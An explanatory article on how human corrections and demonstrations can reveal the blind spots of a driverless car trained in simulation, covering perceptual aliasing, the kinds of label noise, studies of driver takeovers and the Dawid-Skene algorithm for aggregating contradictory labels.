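# Using human feedback to find the blind spots of a driverless car trained in simulation

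## Why can a well-trained car mistake an ambulance for an ordinary car?

Driverless cars do much of their early driving in simulators, computer programs that imitate roads, traffic and the car's own movements. Simulated driving is cheap, and its crashes hurt nobody. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include, so a car that drives well in it can still make mistakes on a real road, often with no sign of hesitation. Researchers call situations where this happens blind spots. One way to find them is to have people either watch the car and step in when it errs, or drive themselves while the car compares their choices with its own. A second program then learns from the disagreements to predict where the car's driving is likely to fail.

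The idea comes from Ramya Ramakrishnan, then a graduate student, and Julie Shah at MIT, and Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research. Kamar and Horvitz had earlier helped develop a search for the confident errors of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The group's 2018 paper, *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a simulator that teaches a car to drive, turn and stop, but has no ambulances or fire engines in it. On a real road, the car keeps driving near an ambulance when it should pull over. The group presented this paper in Stockholm in July 2018. A second conference paper, written with Besmira Nushi of Microsoft, followed in 2019, and a longer journal article in 2020.

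The ambulance is an illustrative example. In the MIT News article *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, Matheson (2019) reports that the researchers tested the method on video games with a simulated human, and describes real cars and robots as the next step.

### Learning to drive by reward

The car in the example learns by reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, as the problem of learning behaviour by trial and error in a changing environment. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car being in the middle lane with a van 20 metres ahead. An action is something the car can do in that state, such as braking or changing lanes. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The policy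 is the learned rule that picks an action for every state, and training adjusts it to maximise the total reward over time.

The car receives only a numerical reward for the action it took. Unlike a learner driver, it has no instructor to say which action would have been best. Its policy can therefore be excellent wherever the rewards have shaped it and arbitrary everywhere else.

For most of their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the learner perceives the exact state of its environment. This can be true in a simulator, where the situation and the car's description of it are the same list of numbers. On a road, the real state, which includes an ambulance's siren, differs from the observation, which is the situation as the car represents it. When several real states give the same observation, the car is subject to perceptual aliasing, a term from the early 1990s. *Reinforcement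 Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but its view is the same in both cases.

Aliasing does no harm by itself. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) contains a toy problem with two dark rooms, one holding treasure and the other a tiger. An agent that enters either room stays there for good. The rooms produce the same observation, but the agent doesn't need to tell them apart because no action inside changes the outcome. It makes its choice earlier, in front of the doors, where the observations differ. The car, however, must act while an ambulance and an ordinary car look the same to it, even though they call for different actions.

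### Two ways to miss an ambulance

The papers give two reasons why an ambulance and a white van might produce the same observation. The reasons are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in how much of the problem can be fixed.

In the 2018 paper and the 2020 article, the car lacks the means to tell an ambulance from an ordinary car. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that represents both as "big white car". The car may lack a sensor it needs. Lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser light, measures shape but does not detect colour, while a camera records colour but measures shape less well. The information may also be lost after the sensors collect it. A camera might record the flashing lights, for example, while the features passed to the policy include only size, colour, position and speed.

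*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) assumes a better-equipped car, which perceives many features but has learned to ignore most of them. Usually that is sensible, since features such as the colour of the trees have no bearing on how to drive. In simulation, the car learned to rely on the distance to nearby vehicles and its current lane because those affected how it should drive. An input that signals an ambulance would have stayed at zero throughout, so nothing in training would have led the car to give it weight. In the highway game built for the paper, the car has 27 inputs describing the nearest ambulance in each lane, but it finishes training without meeting an ambulance. Science News' *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance* describes a delivery robot trained in a virtual city without emergency vehicles, which may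 pick up the sound of a siren and roll onto the crossing anyway.

A car without the right sensors doesn't get the information it needs, while a car without the right training gets it but doesn't use it. A bystander couldn't tell which fault was to blame, because the car drives on in both cases. Matheson describes a car with both faults, which lacked the training and, "more importantly", lacks the sensors.

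### What counts as a blind spot

Since aliasing can be harmless, a definition of a blind spot has to bring in what the car does. Write s for a real state, O(s) for the observation that it produces, and π(o) for the action that the policy picks on observation o. An overseer, who sees the real state, judges that action. The overseer may be a person, or a machine with better or different sensors. The verdict A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is unacceptable. An observation o is then a blind spot if

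there exists a real state s with O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

An observation is a blind spot if the car's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces it. The formula in the 2018 and 2020 papers leaves out the condition O(s) = o, which appears only in the sentence that follows, but the condition is necessary. There is always some state, such as one with a child on the road, in which driving on is unacceptable. Without the condition, every observation that leads the car to drive on would therefore count as a blind spot.

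The observation "big white car alongside" is a blind spot if even one ambulance can produce it, however rarely that happens and even if the car passes nine hundred delivery vans correctly. Because the definition applies to the observation, the warning also has to cover every harmless van that looks the same to the car, which makes it awkward to use.

The 2019 paper defines the term differently, by the size of the mistake. For each real-world state, it subtracts the long-run reward of the car's action from that of the best action, assuming the best possible driving afterwards in both cases. A blind spot is a region where states with a difference above a threshold ε form clusters. The ambulance is a blind spot under either definition, but this one locates the blind spot in the world and makes explicit how much reward the mistake loses. Nobody can compute the difference directly, because that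 would require the best policy for the real world, which the car does not have.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

If the first cause holds, and none of the car's features distinguish an ambulance from a big white car, training the car for longer in the simulator won't correct the mistake. Every extra mile presents observations the car can already handle, and each time it drives past a big white car, it gets feedback that this was right. The car gets better at driving in the simulator but still mistakes ambulances for ordinary cars. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that such a car cannot learn to act optimally "regardless of the quantity" of simulated experience.

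Adding ambulances to the simulator would not be enough, because a simulated ambulance would still reach the policy as a big white car, now with an occasional penalty that nothing in the policy's input explains. The car also needs a new feature, which engineers can add for ambulances because they already know that ambulances are the problem. The method is meant for cases that nobody has thought of yet, and when a neural network learns its own representation, engineers cannot specify the features in advance at all. In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic simulators and training on many random variations of a scene both help, but assume that the car's representation is good enough to begin with.

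A second remedy is to let the car learn from its mistakes on the road. But its policy assigns one action to each observation, so any change applies to every vehicle that produces that observation. In an invented example, the car loses 100 points for failing to yield to an ambulance and 1 point for pulling over needlessly for a van. If one in a thousand big white vehicles is an ambulance, the car loses an average of 0.1 points per encounter by driving on and 0.999 by pulling over, so a learner that maximises reward keeps driving and retraining changes nothing. Near a hospital, where perhaps one in twenty is an ambulance, it loses 5 points by driving on and 0.95 by pulling over, so the retrained car stops for every delivery van. The better action switches when one in 101 is an ambulance, but either action is wrong for one of the two kinds of vehicle.

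Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence*, a company preprint about teams of AI agents, that a policy that always acts validly exists if and only if, for every observation, all the real states that can produce it share at least one valid action. A policy gives one action per observation, so if it is always valid, that action must be valid in every state that can produce the observation. Conversely, if every observation has such a shared action, the policy can choose it. Choosing at random does not remove this limit. When two states look alike and have no valid action in common, Heng puts the best achievable success rate at one half.

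The condition also implies a solution: an action that is acceptable in both states. Pulling over for every vehicle does not qualify, at least for Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who require the car to drive at the speed limit when there is no ambulance. Asking a human seems to qualify if the answer arrives in time. The researchers therefore train a separate model to predict blind spots and leave the policy unchanged. The car drives as before but gets a warning when it should ask.

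Earlier work on aliasing relied largely on memory. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) describes methods that store past observations, actions or rewards, so that a learner can distinguish situations that look alike now by what led up to them. This would help the robot with the charger behind it, if it had passed the charger on its way. It would help the car only if the stored records differed, for example if ambulances approach in a way that vans do not. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) mentions older algorithms that detect aliasing from whether experience raises or lowers the learner's estimates of future reward. If the estimates for an observation keep rising and then falling again, that observation may be aliased. But to collect this evidence, the car would first have to drive past some real ambulances and experience the consequences.

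Some systems estimate their own uncertainty and act on it. The 2020 article cites a robot that slows down wherever it is unsure of avoiding a collision. Others use novelty detection, which compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if nothing there is similar enough. Both methods rely on the car's observation, which describes an ambulance as a big white car. The simulator was full of big white cars, so the scores indicate a familiar situation and high confidence, and the car gets no warning in the kind of case these methods are meant to catch.

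The ambulance and the van look the same in the car's observation, so anything the car computes from that observation alone will be the same for both, however elaborate the computation. Heng ran a comparable test on a language model. With the deciding event hidden, the model solved between 12 and 17 of 40 tasks, not significantly better than guessing, whether it reasoned for longer, took votes or split the work into roles. When given one sentence stating the event, it solved all 40. An overseer who can see the ambulance likewise supplies the information that the car's observation lacks.

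The second cause is easier to fix because the car does have the feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a van. A simulator with ambulances in it could teach the car to use that feature and treat the two differently. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) still prefer to predict the blind spots and hand over control, because, they argue, learning the right policy can take much more data than learning where the current one fails. Novelty detection now has the opposite problem, which is that it flags too much. A detector with access to every feature picks up the ambulance, but also everything else that differs between the road and the simulator. If the simulated trees were green and the real ones are red, it flags every street as novel.

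### What the car has to go on

The overseer supplies the missing information only for the situations they have judged. To warn the car in other situations, the model has to generalise, using only features that the car perceives. The approach therefore assumes, as the 2018 paper states, that blind spots correlate with something the car can observe rather than occurring at random. The car has no feature for ambulances, but it does perceive size and colour. After the overseer objects a few times near big white vehicles, the model can raise the estimated risk for others like them, at other distances and in other lanes.

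The model can help even though it uses the same inadequate features that make confidence estimates unreliable, because it only has to recognize observations that could be an ambulance. Features that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a white van may still distinguish both from a small red hatchback. But flagging both causes false alarms. If there is one ambulance for every 999 vans, 999 of every 1,000 requests for help would concern a van.

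How well this works depends on how strong the correlation is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that if the car has a noisy feature that can predict 30% of ambulances, the model can learn to hand over control for those. The other 70% would presumably go by without a warning. The correlation may also not exist at all, as with an unmarked police car on its way to an emergency, which is an ordinary saloon in size and colour.

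If nothing the car observes distinguishes an ambulance from an ordinary car, the feedback is still slightly useful. When an overseer rejects the car's own action, that one rejection proves the observation is a blind spot, so the car can store it and ask for help when it recurs. This may help in a simple world with a handful of features, but with continuous measurements of distance and speed, the same observation hardly ever recurs. And if any vehicle might be an emergency vehicle, as far as the car can tell, then nearly every observation with traffic in it is a blind spot by definition, and a car that asks for help at each of them is in effect driven by a human. The remaining option is to change the car itself, for instance by adding a microphone for sirens or a detector for flashing lights. Ramakrishnan and colleagues think discovering blind spots makes such refinements possible, since engineers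 first have to find out which distinction the car is missing.

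## What can a human's feedback tell the car, and what can it hide?

An overseer judges what the car does in the real state of the world, but the car can only store that judgement under what it observed. Suppose large white vans come up alongside the car a hundred times while an overseer is on board. The car drives on each time, the overseer doesn't object, and the car stores a hundred approvals, recorded as 0s, under "big white car alongside". The next vehicle is an ambulance with its siren on. The car drives on again, but this time the overseer takes the wheel, and the car stores the objection there too, as a 1. As Ramakrishnan told Matheson, the system has noted that it "did something wrong, but it doesn't know why". Its record now holds a hundred 0s and a single 1 for the same action under the same observation.

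All 101 verdicts are correct, and they look contradictory only because the car's observation leaves out the siren. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the result state representation noise, where noise means error in the labels. This noise makes an objection far more informative than an approval. By definition, one true objection is enough to establish a blind spot, however many approvals follow. Approvals can't rule out a blind spot, because the next vehicle might be the exception.

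Approvals do add up as evidence, but slowly. If one in a thousand big white vehicles is an ambulance, and the vehicles turn up in random order, the car has a 37% chance of passing a thousand of them without meeting an ambulance. It would need about 3,000 approvals in a row to bring that chance down to 5%. Real traffic is not in random order, so a car supervised on a route with no hospital nearby might collect far more approvals than that without ever meeting an ambulance.

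### Five ways to collect feedback

The 2018 and 2020 papers compare five kinds of feedback. All contain representation noise, because the overseer perceives more than the car does. The kinds differ in who drives, and in whether the overseer judges the car's action or only supplies an action to compare with the car's.

With corrections, the car drives and the overseer watches. If an action is unacceptable, the overseer stops the car and specifies a different action. The car then continues by itself until the next interruption or the end of the task. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count each interruption as an objection and the absence of feedback as approval. Because the overseer is judging the car's own choice, an objection means that this choice was unacceptable. But corrections take a lot of the overseer's time, since somebody has to watch throughout.

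With demonstrations, the overseer drives while the car works out what it would have done at each moment. It records an approval when the two actions match and an objection when they differ. This probably takes the overseer less effort, because they only have to drive normally. But a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. The overseer may overtake a slow van where the car would have stayed behind it, and both choices are fine. The papers call false objections of this kind action mismatch noise.

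Representation noise can make a dangerous observation look safe, while mismatch noise can make a safe one look dangerous. When both are present, a single objection no longer proves that an observation is dangerous, and the researchers have to estimate how often each label is wrong before using it.

Mismatches are easy to define in the games the researchers used. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling fruit, the player can only move left, move right or stay still. A real car's steering angle and speed vary continuously, so the overseer's action would almost never equal the car's, and engineers would have to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch.

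The researchers also tried demonstrations followed by a review. The overseer drives as before, then says whether the car's own action would have been acceptable at each mismatch. In the review, the overseer approves of staying behind the van and confirms that failing to pull over for the ambulance is unacceptable. This removes the mismatch noise but takes more of the overseer's time.

In the two baselines, nobody drives. The researchers pick real states at random, and the overseer either judges the car's action in each state or gives their own action for comparison. Only the comparison introduces mismatch noise. The 2018 paper says that neither baseline is realistic, since people don't give feedback at randomly chosen states. A more basic obstacle on a real road is that picking states at random requires a list of them that already includes the ambulances, and a team with such a list would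 already know about the problem that the method is meant to discover.

| Feedback | Who drives | What the car records | Errors that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The car, while the overseer watches | Approval when the overseer stays silent beside a van; objection when the overseer takes the wheel near an ambulance | Representation noise; few labels from the most dangerous situations |
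| Demonstrations with action mismatches | The overseer | Objection when the overseer pulls over for an ambulance, but also when the overseer overtakes a van that the car would have followed | Representation noise; mismatch noise; labels only from where the overseer drives |
| Demonstrations with a review | The overseer, who then judges the mismatches | Approval for following the van; objection for driving on near the ambulance, if the overseer finds that unacceptable | Representation noise; labels only from where the overseer drives |
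| Random states with action mismatches | Nobody | Objection wherever the overseer's action differs from the car's, with an ambulance or a van | Representation noise; mismatch noise |
| Random states with verdicts | Nobody | Objection to driving on near an ambulance; approval for driving on near a van | Representation noise |

### Strict and lenient overseers

These labels also depend on what the overseer considers acceptable. A strict overseer accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes. To simulate both, Ramakrishnan and colleagues first trained a program that had all the features of each game's "real" version. This let them compute how much long-run reward an action loses compared with the best one, which is the quantity behind the 2019 definition of a blind spot and can't be computed this way on a road. The lenient overseer accepts an action if this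 loss is below a cut-off δ. The researchers ranked all possible mistakes by loss and set δ at the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The lenient overseer in Catcher therefore objected only to about the worst 5% of mistakes.

The car has fewer blind spots under a more lenient overseer, because the overseer's judgment determines what counts as a blind spot. Leniency also makes mismatches less informative. A mismatch is good evidence of an error when the overseer is strict and treats almost any departure from the best action as an error, but many mismatches are false alarms when the overseer accepts most departures.

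On real roads, the link between a mismatch and an objection may be weak. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over behind another vehicle, then compared the assisted car's motion, second by second, with the model's from the same starting point. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model. At a gap of 30 metres, each extra 1 km/h or so of closing speed raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second by about 20%.

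But comparing the car's choice with an average driver's added little to a prediction that already used the closing speed and the gap. The probability that the prediction ranked a moment just before a takeover above a moment without one rose only from 0.756 to 0.765. A mismatch between the car's choice and that of the person in the seat might predict takeovers better.

### Where the feedback comes from

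Standard methods for training a classifier assume that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of situations the classifier will later face. Corrections and demonstrations violate these assumptions, because each moment of a drive follows from the one before and whoever is driving influences which situations come up.

Demonstrations tend to leave out dangerous situations because a good demonstrator avoids them early. The "real" version of Catcher adds bad fruit, which the paddle should avoid but which the trained program cannot tell from good fruit. The overseer moves the paddle away early, so the record contains hardly any moments with the paddle near a bad fruit. The program heads for every fruit, so it will need warnings in those positions. On the road, a good driver might hear the siren and pull over while the ambulance is still 100 metres behind. The car then records a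 mismatch at that distance, but gets no label for what it would face if it kept driving, which is what looks like a big white car right behind its bumper.

Reviewing the mismatches can make this worse. A lenient overseer may say, correctly, that driving on for another second was acceptable when the ambulance was 100 metres back. The mismatch then becomes an approval, leaving no objection about the ambulance in the demonstration. The original mismatch was a false alarm, but it would have led the car to ask for help early. This happened in the game tests with a lenient overseer, where the program did worse with reviewed demonstrations than with unreviewed ones.

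Corrections come from the car's own driving, so they cover more of the situations it will get into by itself than demonstrations do. But they miss the worst of those situations because the overseer steps in first. In Flappy Bird, the simulated overseer let the bird fly slightly too high near a dangerous pipe and stepped in before it went further. A strict overseer intervenes at the first departure from the best action, which makes corrections much like demonstrations. A lenient one waits longer and collects more informative labels, but in a real car this would mean taking more risk.

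The car gets no labels from beyond the point where the overseer intervenes, however long the overseer waits. This matters if a later trip starts there, for instance because someone switches the system on with an ambulance already close behind. In a 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose filling this gap with a system that uses the corrections to estimate which observations tend to follow which. It then copies each objection a few steps forward, to observations the car would probably have reached. Some of these may be harmless, and the car will then ask for help unnecessarily.

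### When the overseer is a person

The overseer in these experiments was a program that judged every action immediately. A person, however, may be silent because they are distracted, haven't seen the hazard or haven't reacted yet, and the car would record each of these silences as approval.

In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers faced failures of this kind in a simulator. The automation missed a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. Although all the drivers had practised on one such failure beforehand, the driver never took over in 32 events, about one in seven. Drivers did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard, so false approvals would probably cluster in situations where people also find the danger hard to see. If an ambulance appears only once while the car is collecting feedback,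 a single lapse by the driver would leave no evidence that the car mishandles ambulances.

Most of these drivers had a windscreen display that outlined the objects the system had detected, drew its planned path, or both. A missing outline could therefore reveal the failure, much as if the overseer could see part of the car's observation. Drivers who saw only the outlines reported greater awareness of the situation than drivers without a display. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

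People may also react more slowly when they mostly watch. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 people in a simulator where the automation repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted much later, by 1.33 standard deviations, when they stepped in only as needed than when they steered along with the automation throughout. People giving corrections would also step in only as needed. Drivers tended to report more control when they had reacted later, so asking them afterwards may not identify the late corrections. The researchers treat the results as preliminary, and the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university community. The researchers also detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the gap.

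Drivers may fail to correct a car without approving of what it is doing, and two fatal crashes in 2024 are extreme cases. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the BlueCruise hands-free system drove into stationary vehicles. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that neither driver braked or tried to steer away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. If the cars had been collecting corrections under the 2018 rule, they would have recorded the drivers' inaction as approval until impact.

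One remedy is to count silence as approval only while the overseer is watching the road. Some cars already monitor this, but the Board found that the monitoring let glances away from the road go unnoticed. Brief glances at the road can also be mistaken for supervision. According to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, the driver in San Antonio spent most of the last five seconds looking at the car's screen. He looked at the road for a fraction of a second 3.6 seconds before hitting the stationary car at about 74 mph, and again 1.6 seconds before, when he was roughly 50 metres away. A rule that accepted any glance as supervision would have recorded approval both times.

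A late correction can also attach an objection to the wrong observation. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the overseer takes 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and act, the car covers 45 metres before the correction. By then, the ambulance may have gone past, leaving a small red hatchback alongside. The car then stores an approval for the big white car and an objection for the hatchback. Both labels are wrong, but the false objection does more lasting damage. The method treats any objection made through a correction as proof, so one late intervention can permanently mark a harmless observation as a blind spot.

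Most research on takeover times does not show how large this delay is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, measures takeover time from the car's request for help to the driver's first conscious input, but a car in an undiscovered blind spot makes no request. Wang and Zhou instead timed drivers' actions relative to when the assistance system logged that it had switched off. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system logged the switch-off, and the median lead was 0.08 seconds. A car should therefore date an objection from the first movement of the pedal or wheel, but this removes only a small part of the delay. The larger part probably comes between the car's mistake and the driver's first movement, which these timings do not measure.

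The danger may also keep growing after the driver steps in. Wang and Zhou found that when drivers braked, the average time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. Attaching the driver's objection to the most dangerous moment would therefore often be wrong, because the human would already be driving by then and the car's mistake would have come earlier.

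Even a prompt takeover may not be an objection, since drivers also take the wheel to turn off or change lanes. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers but analysed only 6,206, after removing turns, lane changes, unclear cases, and stops at red lights and stop signs. Some of those stops could still be valid objections, because the systems could not handle them without the driver. But a car that treated every takeover as an objection would store a false one whenever its driver took an exit. Wang and Zhou sorted the takeovers with automatic rules, then had reviewers check the video and vehicle data. This work would add to the cost of corrections.

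Ramakrishnan and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in 2020. They wrote that slow human reflexes would delay corrections, and that the car would have to work out which earlier action the person objected to. They left these problems to future work, along with tests on real people, who they expected would give fewer labels and introduce additional kinds of noise. They also suggested that overseers could rate actions on a continuous scale instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Such ratings could distinguish a mild preference from an emergency, but only when the overseer is paying enough attention to give them.

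## How are contradictory labels turned into a map of likely errors?

After a period of supervised driving, the car has a list of the observations it has met, each with a count of approvals and objections. For example, "big white car alongside" might have 49 approvals and one objection. To build the blind-spot model, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate how likely each observation on the list is to be a blind spot, then train a classifier on those estimates so that it can also score unlabelled observations. Matheson describes the result as a type of "heat map", which gives each situation from the car's original training a low to high probability of being a blind spot.

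### Why counting votes fails

The simplest way to settle contradictory labels is a majority vote, which gives each observation the label it received most often. An observation with 49 approvals and one objection is labeled "safe". Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, point out that a majority recovers the truth only when labels are right more often than not in both classes. Blind spots don't meet this condition because most of the big white vehicles are vans, so most of the labels are approvals. Collecting more labels then makes the vote more likely to miss the blind spot. If 2% of the labels in a blind spot are objections, a single label identifies it 2% of the time, and a majority of three labels does so only 0.12% of the time.

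The opposite rule is to treat any observation with at least one objection as a blind spot. This works for corrections if the overseer makes no mistakes, but not for demonstrations, because they contain mismatch noise. Suppose the overseer's action differs from the car's in 5% of encounters with safe observations. After 50 encounters each, 92% of the safe observations would have at least one mismatch, and the car would ask for help almost everywhere.

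How strongly an objection indicates a blind spot therefore depends on how often objections occur at safe observations and how often they occur in blind spots. The car has neither rate and can't get them by counting, because its data doesn't show which observations are safe and which are blind spots.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose a method from medicine for this problem. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to measure how often individuals made errors when compiling patient records, even where the patient's true response was unavailable. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess about the true answers and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure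 expectation maximisation, or EM.

For the car, each observation on the list has n labels, of which k are objections. The algorithm keeps a running estimate w of the probability that the observation is a blind spot. It also estimates three numbers that apply to the whole list of N observations:

- α, the share of observations that are blind spots
- p, the share of labels in blind spots that are objections
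- q, the share of labels at safe observations that are objections

At the start, w is the fraction of objections, k/n, so an observation with one objection in 50 labels starts at 0.02. The algorithm then updates the three shared numbers, with each sum Σ running over all observations:

α = Σ w / N

p = Σ w k / Σ w n

q = Σ (1 − w) k / Σ (1 − w) n

α is the average of the current blind-spot probabilities. The objection rate p is the number of objections divided by the number of labels, with each observation weighted by its probability of being a blind spot. The rate q is the same fraction, but with each observation weighted by its probability of being safe.

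With these numbers, the algorithm re-estimates every observation:

w = α pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [α pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − α) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The numerator measures how well "this is a blind spot" explains the k objections and n − k approvals, allowing for how common blind spots are. The denominator adds the same quantity for "this is safe", so w is the blind-spot explanation's share of the total. The formulas in the 2020 article allow any number of classes and reduce to these when there are two.

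The algorithm separates observations into two groups with different objection rates, but the formulas don't identify which group is dangerous, and the fit is equally good if the names are swapped. Starting from the fraction of objections ties the name "blind spot" to the group that draws more of them. The starting values can also affect the final estimates. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which applies a restricted form of Dawid and Skene's model to answers from language models, warns that EM may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, although Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure".

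Ramakrishnan and colleagues preferred Dawid-Skene because it has few parameters, copes with sparse data and had worked consistently across problems. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses it as a standard baseline, along with majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated votes on product categories from several annotators and found that Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, which is also the typical pattern in the car's labels. But the algorithm gained this advantage by learning each annotator's errors, which it can't do for the car because the car's method pools all the labels under one pair of error rates.

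### When an objection is proof

By definition, an overseer who judges correctly never objects at a safe observation. For corrections, reviewed demonstrations and verdicts on random states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this into the algorithm by fixing q at zero and estimating only α and p. With a single objection, the "safe" term in the formula for w becomes zero, so w is exactly 1. Without any objections, the formula reduces to

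w = α (1 − p)ⁿ / [α (1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − α]

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that 10% of observations are blind spots and that 2% of the labels in a blind spot are objections. An observation with 49 approvals and one objection is then certainly a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. With 50 approvals and no objections, the probability of a blind spot falls from 10% to about 3.9%. With only five approvals and no objections, it is still about 9.1%, because a blind spot would usually get five approvals in a row too.

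Among 1,000 observations, 100 are blind spots and 900 are safe. After 50 labels each, about 64 of the blind spots have drawn at least one objection and 36 have drawn none. Those 36 have the same labels as the 900 safe observations, so the chance that an observation with no objections is a blind spot is 36 out of 936, which is the 3.9%.

The certainty after one objection depends on the overseer never objecting by mistake. If one label in a thousand at safe observations were a mistaken objection, the probability after 49 approvals and one objection would be about 46% instead of 100%. A second objection in the same 50 labels would raise it to about 95%. Human overseers sometimes intervene late or for no good reason, so a small estimated q would probably be safer than a fixed zero, though high confidence would then require repeated objections.

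### When an objection may only be a difference in style

With unreviewed demonstrations, safe observations also have mismatches, so the algorithm has to estimate q along with the other numbers. Suppose that 5% of the labels on safe observations are mismatches, compared with 30% on blind spots, and that 10% of observations are again blind spots. A safe observation will then average 2.5 mismatches in 50 labels, and a blind spot 15. An observation with one mismatch in 50 has fewer than the safe average, and the algorithm puts the probability that it is a blind spot at about one in five million. If that one mismatch came from the overseer pulling over for an ambulance, the algorithm has discounted the only evidence of the car's mistake.

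| Assumed objection rates | Labels in the illustration | Majority vote | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 0%, blind spot 2% | 5 approvals | Safe | 9.1% |
| Safe 0%, blind spot 2% | 50 approvals | Safe | 3.9% |
| Safe 0%, blind spot 2% | 49 approvals, 1 objection | Safe | 100% |
| Safe 5%, blind spot 30% | 49 matches, 1 mismatch | Safe | 0.00002% |
| Safe 5%, blind spot 30% | 42 matches, 8 mismatches | Safe | 33% |
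| Safe 5%, blind spot 30% | 41 matches, 9 mismatches | Safe | 80% |

When ambulances are rare, more demonstrations make the algorithm more confident that the observation is safe. If one big white vehicle in 50 is an ambulance and the overseer's usual 5% mismatch rate holds for the vans, about 7% of the labels will be mismatches. With the assumed rates, the evidence favours "blind spot" in the long run only if mismatches exceed about 14.6%, which would take roughly one ambulance in every ten big white vehicles.

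### One error rate for all blind spots

The ambulance disappears in this example because the algorithm assigns the same objection rate to every blind spot. The real rate depends on how often the dangerous state occurs, which varies between observations. A large white vehicle with a raised roof, close behind the car in the left lane, may be an ambulance once in twenty encounters, while a large white vehicle parked at the kerb may be an ambulance only once in several thousand.

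The assumption also causes errors when objections are reliable. The rarer the danger in a blind spot, the more the algorithm underestimates the probability that the blind spot exists. Suppose one encounter in a thousand in a blind spot involves an ambulance, and the car collects 1,000 approvals there. An algorithm that assumes a 2% objection rate in every blind spot would put the probability at about one in five billion, because 1,000 encounters without an objection would be nearly impossible at that rate. With the correct rate of 0.1%, the probability is about 3.9%.

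Statisticians have found the same weakness in other uses of the model. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) tested it on dental X-rays that five dentists had each checked for early decay, and on pairs of sentences that online workers had judged. They fitted the model to these ratings and used it to generate artificial ones. The artificial ratings didn't match the real ones, because the model treats every X-ray with decay as equally hard to recognise. Only models that gave each item its own difficulty and kept separate error rates for positive and negative items passed the tests.

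Zhang and Martinez measured how wrong the estimates can be. They had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, and compared the estimated error rates with those from human labels. Because some answers were consistently harder to judge than others, the ten judgements carried far less information than ten independent ones. A statistical model with a single error rate per class underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which wrong answers were accepted never contained the value from the human labels.

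Zhang and Martinez's remedy adds one parameter for how much the rate varies between items. For the car, this would allow for some blind spots that draw objections often and others that hardly ever do, so approvals would lower the probability of a blind spot more slowly. If the objection rates of blind spots averaged 2% but varied enough to give labels on the same observation a correlation of 0.02, 1,000 approvals would leave the probability at about 0.5%, compared with one in five billion if every blind spot had the same 2% rate. In Zhang and Martinez's tests on a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding the parameter raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 90%, for both the error rate and the share of right answers.

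Variation is harder to estimate than a single rate, which itself requires repeated labels. Zhang and Martinez note that separating two unknown rates takes at least three labels per item, and that adding the variation parameter generally takes five. A car that encounters most observations only once or twice would have too few labels for either.

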